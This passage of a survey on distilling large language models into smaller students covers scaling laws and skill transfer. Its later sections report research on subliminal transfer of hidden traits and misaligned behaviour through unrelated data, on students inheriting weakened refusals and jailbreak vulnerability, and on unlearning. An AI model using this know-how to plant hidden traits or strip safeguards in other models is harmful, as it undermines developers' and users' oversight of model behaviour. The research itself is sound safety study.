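Across 100 open models, release date made no detectable difference to how many rare facts a model stored, after accounting for size. Developers adopted distillation widely over those years, so it seems to have done little to help small models store more rare facts. However, the test exaggerates the link with size because Li discarded questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong.

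### Laws for reasoning

The Apple law covers pre-training, but much of the reasoning ability in recent students comes from later stages. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, fitted a law to students that learned math from a teacher's scores on their own text. They used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B in all 25 combinations of teacher and student, after training the teachers by reinforcement learning. With sizes in billions of parameters, their formula for the student's best result is:

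Student's error rate = 0.97 × (student's size)^−0.30 × (teacher's size)^0.27 × (teacher's error rate)^0.95

The formula predicts that, of two teachers with the same score, the smaller will produce the better student. For example, if the teacher scores 80%, it predicts that a 14B student will score about 84% with a 7B teacher and about 87% with a 3B teacher.

The formula treats any teacher larger than the student as if it were the student's size, because the larger teachers brought little or no consistent benefit. The 0.5B student reached 40.8% with the 3B teacher but 37.7% with the 14B teacher. If the pattern held for flagships, a 27B student would learn no more math from a two-trillion-parameter teacher than from another 27B model trained by reinforcement learning.

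That would severely limit what a withheld model can pass on, but other results do not fit it well. R1's 32B student far outscored the same base model trained by reinforcement learning. One possible reason for the mismatch is that R1's student learned from complete written solutions, while the Qwen2.5 students learned only from scores on their own attempts.

No comparable law covers written traces. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested many pairings and found no simple rule for predicting a student's results from its teacher's size or score. Teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B did, and R1's traces often failed to produce strong results in a 3B student. Teachers from unrelated model families also tended to produce worse students, perhaps because their style of reasoning was harder to imitate.

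The reversal does not always occur either. *ForkLeft* (2026) distilled ordinary language models into diffusion models, which can fill in several tokens at once instead of writing them in order. A 4B student gained an average of 2.9 points from a 4B teacher, 3.5 from an 8B teacher and 4.9 from a 30B teacher, with no sign of levelling off. The student's design and the training method therefore affect how much a stronger teacher helps, though even the 30B teacher is far smaller than a flagship.

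### Loss and particular skills

Loss is an average over all tokens, so a student can nearly match its teacher's loss and still lack a rare skill, because a skill that affects one token in a million barely changes the average. The Apple experiments provide especially little evidence about reasoning and specialist knowledge, since most of the models scored near chance on GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of academic subjects.

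Different skills also respond differently to distillation, and a single loss figure would hide these differences. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) fitted separate formulas for mathematics, code and question answering. For mathematics and code, the best predictor was how many times training reused the same text. Predicting question answering required both the total amount of training and the amount of distinct text. In the tested range, question answering improved while mathematics and code changed less, and heavy reuse of the text could reverse the effect.

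A lower loss does not prove that the student learned from the teacher's knowledge. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained over 4,000 models on images, sound and text. For some models, they replaced the teacher's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which contains no information about the task, and these models often improved more than the distilled ones. Part of the benefit of distillation may therefore come from discouraging overconfident predictions. The size of this effect could be quite different for a flagship's students, because the models were tiny by current standards and most experiments used a student the same size as the teacher.

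The scale of the experiments also makes it harder to apply any of these laws to withheld models. Behemoth has about 160 times as many parameters as the largest model in the Apple study, and Google does not publish the sizes of its Gemini flagships. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the Apple law describes pre-training on existing text. Busbridge and colleagues expected their broader findings to hold for students trained on a teacher's written outputs, as R1's students were, but did not test this.

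## Controlled experiments on which abilities transfer

Scaling laws don't show which abilities a student gains or why. Researchers can investigate both by changing the teacher, the training data or the student one at a time. They need a teacher they can run freely, so most experiments use open teachers, and most of the students have 14 billion parameters or fewer.

### Early evidence that students copied style

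In the best-known early experiment, Gudibande and colleagues (2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the students' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but on automatic tests the students closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The students had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its factual accuracy, and the raters often missed the difference.

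R1's students also learned only from written text, yet they far outscored their base models in mathematics. More recent experiments suggest why.

### Choosing the questions and the teacher

*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 experiments by the OpenThoughts project to find which training data produces the best small reasoning model. For each experiment, the team changed only one step of the data recipe, prepared 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science.

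| Step varied | Options compared | Average scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of code questions | Best and worst | 38.8 and 21.6 | 17.2 |
| Number of code sources | Two and sixteen | 41.3 and 36.4 | 4.9 |
| Teacher, on code questions | QwQ-32B and R1 | 44.2 and 42.3 | 1.9 |
| Selection of math answers | Random and checked by GPT | 41.6 and 40.0 | 1.6 |

The choice of questions mattered far more than the choice between two strong teachers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 outperforms it by 8% on GPQA Diamond and by 23% on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. An unsuitable teacher could still greatly lower students' scores. Students of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 29.0 overall and just 0.5 on code. Checking the answers did not help, so DeepSeek's discarding of wrong solutions may have contributed less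 to R1's students than it seems.

The team then scaled up its best recipe to 1.2 million examples, with 16 answers from QwQ-32B to each question. The resulting model is OpenThinker3-7B.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (starting model) | OpenThinker3-7B | R1's 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 16.3 | 51.7 | 34.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 53.7 | 33.2 |
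| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7 | 10.2 | 12.4 |

OpenThinker3-7B leads R1's student by 15 to 21 points on the first three tests, but this comparison is not controlled, because R1's student started from a model specialised in mathematics and was trained on 800,000 samples. The 20.5-point lead on GPQA Diamond is also doubtful. DeepSeek reported 49.1 for its student, which would cut the lead to 4.6 points. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) also gives the starting model a higher score on that test, 36.4, so the OpenThoughts setup may have underrated both it and R1's student.

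Such differences are too small to explain the gains over the starting model in mathematics and code, which are consistent with what Gudibande and colleagues found. Their students improved on tasks that the training data covered heavily, and the newer datasets consist mostly of mathematics and code. These datasets are also much larger, with R1's samples containing almost 30 times as many tokens as the largest dataset in the 2023 study. The newer base models were probably also pre-trained on far more mathematics. There is still little sign of transfer to fields that the data doesn't cover, as the scores on Humanity's Last Exam suggest.

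### Small students and long traces

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested whether small students can learn from the long reasoning traces that strong models write. They trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 math problems. They compared two 32B teachers, one writing short solutions and the other long ones, and also compared a 3B teacher with a 72B teacher. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five math tests.

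| Student | Short traces | Long traces | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and larger ones did better with long traces. Mixing one long trace with every four short ones raised the 3B student's score to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. Small students that specialised in mathematics had less trouble with long traces, so a lack of background knowledge may be part of the problem.

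The number of examples probably matters too. The 3B student scored 56.2 on the MATH test after training on long traces, while R1's 1.5B student scored 83.9 on MATH-500, a subset of that test. R1's student trained on about a hundred times as many examples, though it also started from a model specialised in mathematics. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites another study in which small students got sharply worse after training on even a small amount of long-trace data.

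A more basic problem is that Li and colleagues compared the students only with one another. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) reran the Qwen experiments with the same data and added each student's score before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse. The best results in the table may therefore often come from the distillation that did the least damage. The cause is uncertain, but students trained with fewer weight updates lost less.

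Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average. For each teacher, they also used every problem it solved, whereas Li and colleagues had used only problems that both teachers solved.

- With 14B and 72B teachers, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks. On eight of them, the smallest students tended to do better with the weaker teacher.
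- With teachers that wrote short and long traces, distillation reliably helped on ten tasks, and only two showed this pattern.
- Where the two teachers' own scores differed greatly, the stronger one produced students that were at least as good.

The stronger teachers had an advantage mainly because they solved more problems, which gave their students more examples. A flagship could have the same advantage, since it can solve problems that no smaller teacher solves. Most of the results come from single runs on small test sets, so the counts are approximate.

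Li and colleagues also found that long traces and larger teachers mostly changed how readily a student used words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". This looks like the style copying that Gudibande and colleagues described, but a change of style can also change the answer, because "wait" in a reasoning trace often introduces a check of the previous step. Such words are not essential to better reasoning, though. When Kim and colleagues trained small models by reinforcement learning, the answers improved without becoming noticeably longer or containing more of these words.

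### On-policy distillation in Qwen3

Alibaba used on-policy distillation to train the six smaller Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. The procedure in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* amounts to these steps:

1. The student trains on answers written by larger Qwen3 models, some with a reasoning trace and some without. This gives it basic reasoning skills.
2. The training software picks a prompt, and the student writes its own answer.
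3. A teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, reads that answer and computes logits for every position in it.
4. The software measures how far the student's probabilities at each position are from the teacher's, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference.
5. The updated student answers new prompts, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

The measure in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Alibaba's description does not specify its direction. Huang and colleagues use the following form for on-policy distillation, where q is the student's probability for a token and p is the teacher's:

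KL divergence = Σᵢ qᵢ · log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

In the earlier tea example, the divergence is 0.08 for Student A and 4.14 for Student B. Nearly all of Student B's divergence comes from "drawer", to which it assigned a high probability and the teacher a probability near zero.

This feedback is much more detailed than a reward. If a student writes "7 × 8 = 54" in the middle of a long solution, the teacher's low probability for "54" shows exactly where the error is. Reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for the whole solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that a reward provides about one bit of information per attempt, while the information from distillation grows with the length of the answer.

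Alibaba compared the two methods on an 8B student that had already completed step 1, using only math and code prompts. In the last column, the baseline is the model trained by reinforcement learning and the teacher is Qwen3-32B.

| | After step 1 | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation | Qwen3-32B | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 81.4 | 49% |
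| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 | 72.9 | 57% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 | 65.7 | 58% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 68.4 | 28% |
| GPU-hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 | – | – |

On-policy distillation produced higher scores with a tenth of the GPU-hours. Alibaba did not specify which of the two teachers it used. If it used the larger one, the shares are 38%, 38%, 42% and 20%. Whichever it used, the student gained least on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on specialist knowledge.

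The 1,800 GPU-hours cannot include training the teacher. The baseline had also learned from larger models in step 1, so the shares leave out whatever that step contributed. Mistral's results with Magistral suggest that a better reinforcement learning recipe might also narrow the difference.

Alibaba used the same two phases for its smaller models that process images, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Some skill with images passes to much smaller students. In *Switch-KD* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a 0.5B student of a 3B teacher improved by an average of 3.6 points on ten image tests.

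### Solving new problems or solving old ones more reliably

Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, helps show whether a student has learned to solve new problems. In Alibaba's experiment, on-policy distillation raised pass@64 from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025. Each gain is only one problem, since each test has 30. Reinforcement learning left both scores unchanged, and Alibaba took this as a sign that distillation had expanded the student's reasoning.

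*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that R1's 7B student kept a lead over its base model. This is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show whether the student gained new knowledge or better reasoning habits.

Kim and colleagues ran two experiments that bear on this. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning, which raised its score on 500 MATH problems from 62.6% to 74.8%. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the original model on written solutions to the training questions:

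- A copy trained on the original model's own correct solutions scored 63.4%.
- A copy trained on correct solutions from the improved version scored 74.2%, which closed 95% of the gap.

A student trained on the teacher's written solutions can therefore learn almost everything the teacher gained from reinforcement learning, at least when the two models are the same size and the test resembles the training questions.

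The other experiment led Kim and colleagues to conclude that distillation extends a model's capability only by bringing in new knowledge. They trained a student only on a teacher's solutions to questions that the base model could already answer at least occasionally. The range of problems the student could solve did not grow as it had for the student that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and released. However, DeepSeek's student had also trained on far more questions, and a larger and more varied set of examples might have widened the range even without new knowledge.

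### Copying the teacher's mistakes

Students can also learn a teacher's errors. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured this by comparing distilled models with control models that had learned nothing from the teacher. They calculated how much distillation increased agreement with the teacher in two cases:

Increase when the teacher is right = student's agreement − control's agreement, on inputs the teacher gets right

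Increase when the teacher is wrong = student's agreement − control's agreement, on inputs the teacher gets wrong

In many of the experiments, distillation made the student only slightly more like the teacher than the controls were. When the resemblance was substantial, the student's agreement with the teacher often rose more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on inputs it got right. Giving the teacher's probabilities more weight in training strengthened this effect. The researchers also showed that distillation could reliably copy specific errors.

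Part of this imbalance may arise because agreement has less room to rise on inputs the teacher gets right. Suppose a control already agrees with the teacher on 95% of those inputs and on 50% of the inputs the teacher gets wrong. Agreement can then rise by at most 5 percentage points on the first group and 50 on the second. The student still acquires errors it would not otherwise have made, but the imbalance does not prove that errors are easier to learn than correct answers. The language models in the study were also trained only on Shakespeare, so the result may not apply to a flagship's student.

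### More computation without more parameters

A small student may fail to learn from a strong teacher because it does too little computation per token. To test this, Huang and colleagues changed how a 0.4B student computes while keeping its size almost the same. An ordinary model passes each token through its layers once. Their recurrent student also feeds the final layer's output for each token into every layer when it processes the next token. This adds 3.2% more parameters, and generating text takes about 1.1 times as long.

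The researchers trained ordinary and recurrent student models on math solutions, with and without on-policy distillation. Their largest teacher, with 3.9 billion parameters, scored 51.8 on GSM8K and 34.8 on MATH-500.

| Student | GSM8K, no teacher | GSM8K, 3.9B teacher | Share of the gap closed | MATH-500, no teacher | MATH-500, 3.9B teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
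| Ordinary | 31.8 | 36.5 | 24% | 23.6 | 28.2 | 41% |
| Recurrent | 40.5 | 47.2 | 59% | 26.6 | 34.2 | 93% |

On GSM8K, the ordinary student scored between 35.7 and 36.7 with all five teachers, although the teachers' own scores ranged from 40.1 to 51.8. The recurrent student improved from 44.0 with the smallest teacher to 47.2 with the largest. It had most of its advantage on GSM8K even without a teacher, so it had a smaller gap to close, which inflates the share it closed. But it also gained more points from the largest teacher than the ordinary student did on both tests.

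The result was weaker for an existing model. Huang and colleagues converted Qwen2.5-0.5B to the recurrent design during distillation from a 7B teacher. The converted model scored higher than the ordinary one, but it benefited more from the teacher on only one of two benchmarks. It gained 3.8 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH-500, compared with 4.4 and 1.4 for the ordinary model. Each result comes from a single run, and the recurrent model took about 2.3 times as long to train per step.

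If the effect holds for larger models, developers could release students that reason better without needing much more memory. Extra computation would probably improve factual recall less, because it adds almost no room to store facts.

### Long texts

A student can acquire long-context ability from its teacher without training on any long documents. In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.1B student on the logits of Llama 4 Scout, which Meta says learned from Behemoth. The student first trained on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048 tokens, then on 10 billion more in sequences of 128,000, each packed with short, unrelated documents. A mask kept the student from using one document to predict another, and half the documents had fewer than about 470 words.

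The researchers then tested how well the student could find pieces of information in long texts. It scored zero after the first stage. After the second, students trained on Scout's soft targets consistently did better than those trained on the same text with hard targets.

Soft targets may help because they contain traces of a token's position. Models like Scout encode position by rotating some of their internal values by an angle that depends on where the token is. Huber and colleagues repeated one passage 64 times in a single input and compared the predictions at the same point in each copy. The ten most likely tokens were largely the same, but their probabilities and order shifted with position, while the hard target would be identical every time. The student can learn from these differences, much as the student model in Hinton and colleagues' experiment learned to recognize the digit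 3 without seeing an example of it.

The tests covered only finding information in a long text, which is easier than reasoning over it, and the experiment used one teacher and one small student. The method also requires the teacher's logits. In Alibaba's models, long-context ability falls faster than short-context ability as models get smaller. On RULER, a set of retrieval tests, Qwen3-4B gets 97% of Qwen3-235B-A22B's score at 4,000 tokens but only 73% at 128,000. That comparison has no undistilled baseline.

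### Facts and tool use

There is little controlled evidence on factual knowledge, because none of these experiments measured plain recall before and after distillation. The closest is OpenThoughts, which used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Its own model did not beat the starting model's score of 12.7, and neither did any of the seven other 7B and 8B reasoning models in the comparison, whether they had learned from traces, by reinforcement learning or both. The questions are so hard for models of this size that the test might miss a modest gain, but the result is consistent with Gemma 3's low SimpleQA scores and with the limits on how many facts a small model can store.

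The best available evidence on agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools, is a set of scores in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. The scores include results on BFCL v3, which tests whether a model calls tools correctly.

| Model | BFCL v3 (tool calls) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 70.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, distilled | 70.4 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, distilled | 65.9 | 73.8 |
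| Qwen3-0.6B, distilled | 46.4 | 10.7 |
| R1 | 56.9 | 79.8 |
| R1's Qwen 32B student | 53.5 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.8 | 18.8 |
| R1's Llama 8B student | 21.5 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.6 | 6.3 |

Among Alibaba's students, tool-calling ability declines less than mathematical ability as model size decreases. R1's students are far better at mathematics than ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same size but worse at calling tools, probably because R1's samples consist mostly of mathematics and code.

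These scores come from finished models that differ in many ways, and Alibaba did not use the same tool-call format to test every model. Calling a tool correctly is only a small part of agentic work, which can involve hours of planning and recovering from errors. A controlled test would train matched students with and without a strong teacher's records of such work, then give them long tasks.

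## Experiments on inherited behaviour and on abilities left out

Along with skills, a student may acquire a flagship's preferences, political biases and tendency to refuse harmful requests. The flagship's developer may want to pass on only some of these traits, and may also want to publish a student that lacks a dangerous ability its teacher has.

### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from data that have nothing to do with it. Several groups have since repeated the basic experiment:

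1. Researchers give a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher writes continuations of random number lists.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. This copy is the student.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal. They compare its answers with those of a control student, which trained on numbers from a copy that had no such instruction.

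*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect and extended it to public figures. A Qwen student trained on number lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the biased teacher's lists from a normal model's, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.50.

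The effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral 8B. It was reversed for a few animals, which the students named less often after training.

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour. Hughes (2026) reported in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that models can pick up violent tendencies from training data that never mention violence.

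Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical argument that depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. A simplified version uses squared error. Suppose training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input x, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) is a matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. One training step towards the teacher's output, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

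Student's change = η · J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

The overlap between the two models' changes is then

Δ · (student's change) = η · ‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the input is about.

For example, a model might have two weights, both starting at 0. Its output on number lists is the sum of the weights, and its owl preference is the first weight. Raising the first weight to 1 produces a teacher whose owl preference and number output are both 1. A student that starts as a copy of the original model and is trained to match that output ends with both weights at 0.5. Its owl preference is therefore 0.5, although it trained only on numbers. If owl preference had depended instead on a third weight that did not affect the number output, the same training would have left the student's preference at 0.

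Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a similar process in real language models. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing that shift in the student removed more than half of the acquired preference.

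Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which may be why the effect rarely transfers between them. When Blank and colleagues steered an OLMo model towards a trait, it became worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with that trait had generated.

### Students with a different starting model

Students of withheld models usually start from different weights than their teachers. Maverick and Behemoth differ in size, so they cannot have shared starting weights, and R1's students started as Qwen and Llama models. If subliminal learning strictly required shared starting weights, such students could not pick up a flagship's hidden traits from unrelated text. They could still imitate any trait visible in the teacher's answers.

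For number lists, the condition roughly holds. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number lists. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on them named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none before training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the condition more systematically with small open models. They varied the starting weights, training data order, size and architecture, and compared students of biased teachers with control students. The last column of the table covers only the students that favoured the animal more than every control did.

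| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
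| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The result in every row is statistically distinguishable from chance, so the effect does not require the teacher and student to start from the same model. But the typical effect between different models was small, and the strongest cases often came after training so long that the student's general language ability had declined.

Soft targets weaken the condition much further. Tang and colleagues also used on-policy distillation and removed any passage that mentioned the preferred animal. A preference for bears still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of them the student acquired more of the preference from the other model than from a biased copy of its own starting model.

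Much of this transfer was visible in the teacher's probabilities. The biased teacher ranked words related to bears among its ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as the unbiased model did, so the student could learn the preference directly. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one.

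Google used on-policy distillation for Gemma 2, and Meta used it for Muse Glimmer. In both cases, a flagship's preferences could therefore reach a student with different starting weights, even if nobody would notice those preferences in the training text.

It is less clear how much the number-list experiments matter in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect appeared with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small add-on to the weights, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the student's system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The untrained model named them in 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when training all the weights, but in a model with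 only 160 million parameters.

### Refusals in students

Training on harmless data can also pass on a teacher's tendency to comply with harmful requests. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two teachers' refusals to varying degrees and had them answer 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained copies of the original models on those answers. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model complied with.

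| Weakening of the teacher | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

At the strongest setting, the Qwen student acquired (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 61%, of the teacher's increase in compliance. The Llama student acquired 32%, although that figure is less reliable because a fifth of its teacher's answers had become garbled. Every student started from the same model as its teacher, so the figures may not apply when a small student is distilled from a flagship.

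R1's students learned directly from its written answers, but they did not share its starting model. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 70B student with Llama 3.3 70B, the safety-trained model DeepSeek made it from. The table gives the percentage of responses to unsafe requests that the researchers' automated judge classed as safe.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | 70B student | R1 |
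|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of government and company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student was less safe than its starting model on all four tests. On two of them it was less safe than R1 too, so imitation of R1 cannot fully explain the decline. Better reasoning also made some unsafe answers more useful to a wrongdoer. In the phishing test, the student scored 1.96 out of 5 for manipulative skill, compared with 1.61 for Llama 3.3.

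Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the teacher is safe and the data are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three safety-trained teachers into smaller models that were already safety-trained. They also fine-tuned copies of the smaller models on the same data without a teacher. For each student, the table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the test where distillation did the most damage.

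| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

For Gemma and Qwen, the damage was about as great without a teacher. Removing from the training data the markers that divide a chat into turns prevented most of the damage in these two models, but also reduced the improvement in following instructions.

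Choosing a safer teacher does not reliably solve the problem. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make students resist jailbreaks by training them on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini, which was vulnerable to only 3.1% of the attacks. The students became less safe. One possible explanation in the paper is that distillation magnified the teacher's few weaknesses.

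Tests in Chinese gave more mixed results for R1's students. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested all six in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. The averages below are calculated from their published scores.

| Average over six models | Instruction-tuned counterparts | R1's students |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identification of risky content | 76.2% | 74.0% |
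| Refusal of risky questions | 60.7% | 59.4% |
| Harmful answers | 5.6% | 3.1% |

The students refused slightly less often but also gave fewer harmful answers. This is not a clean before-and-after comparison, because Zhang and colleagues compared the students with versions that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek built at least the 7B and 32B students on plain base models, which have few safeguards to lose.

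The students could not have acquired all of R1's safeguards, because some are outside its weights. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in DeepSeek's tests, more than 20% of R1's responses were unsafe when it ran alone, compared with about 10% when a separate risk-control system checked its conversations. Anyone who downloads a student has to supply such a system themselves.

Even the refusals a student does learn may be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined R1's 8B Llama student and found that, for some prompts, the first sentence of the reasoning trace determined whether the student refused. The paper suggests that distillation may be partly responsible, since the student could be copying the form of careful reasoning without its function.

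### A censored teacher and an uncensored student

DeepSeek's models avoid or soften many topics that are politically sensitive in China. In July 2026 the company CTGT trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, to test whether the American model would acquire this censorship along with financial skills (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026, *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*).

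To measure censorship, they paired each China-sensitive question with a similar one about another country. One pair covered the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges from American companies scored every answer from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more censorship. The table covers 76 pairs of political questions, though a few answers from the American models were not usable. The gap is the average difference in score within pairs.

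| Model | China-sensitive questions | Matched questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by itself | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |

The student's financial reasoning improved, but its answers on sensitive topics were no more censored than before. CTGT sells models of this kind to financial firms and so has an interest in the result, although it published its questions, data and code.

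The finding also has a narrow scope. The student trained on financial reasoning, so it had few chances to see the teacher evade a political question. It also started from a different model than the teacher did, which makes subliminal transfer unlikely. A student trained on DeepSeek's answers about Chinese history might well behave differently.

The study is also only weak evidence that skills transfer more easily than censorship. A version of GPT-OSS trained on its own corrected work improved just as much, so the skill did not have to come from DeepSeek.

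### Removing an ability before distillation

A developer that wants to leave out an ability can try to remove it from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Existing methods mostly suppress the ability, and a little retraining brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that distilling the suppressed model into a fresh one makes the removal much more durable. Their procedure was as follows:

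1. They trained a model on two abilities, one to keep and one to remove. One model, with 100 million parameters, learned English and Korean from a billion tokens of each, and Korean was the ability to remove. Another learned arithmetic, and they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.
2. They suppressed the unwanted ability with a standard unlearning method.
3. They used the suppressed model as the teacher for a student of the same design with random starting weights. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary training text.
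4. They trained the student on the removed material for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates, and recorded the fastest recovery.

The suppressed models recovered the missing ability quickly, while the distilled students took much longer, in some cases almost as long as a model trained from scratch on data without the unwanted material.

A control experiment shows why the random starting weights matter. Lee and colleagues trained two models to match the outputs of a model that had never seen the unwanted material. One started as the original model, with both abilities, and the other started with random weights. After training, the two models behaved almost identically, but the one that started as the original relearned the missing ability far faster. Its weights still held much of that ability, even though its outputs no longer showed it.

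The result depends on how well the developer suppresses the ability in the teacher. In arithmetic, the best unlearning method left 80% accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. Another method left 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from that teacher was less resistant to relearning.

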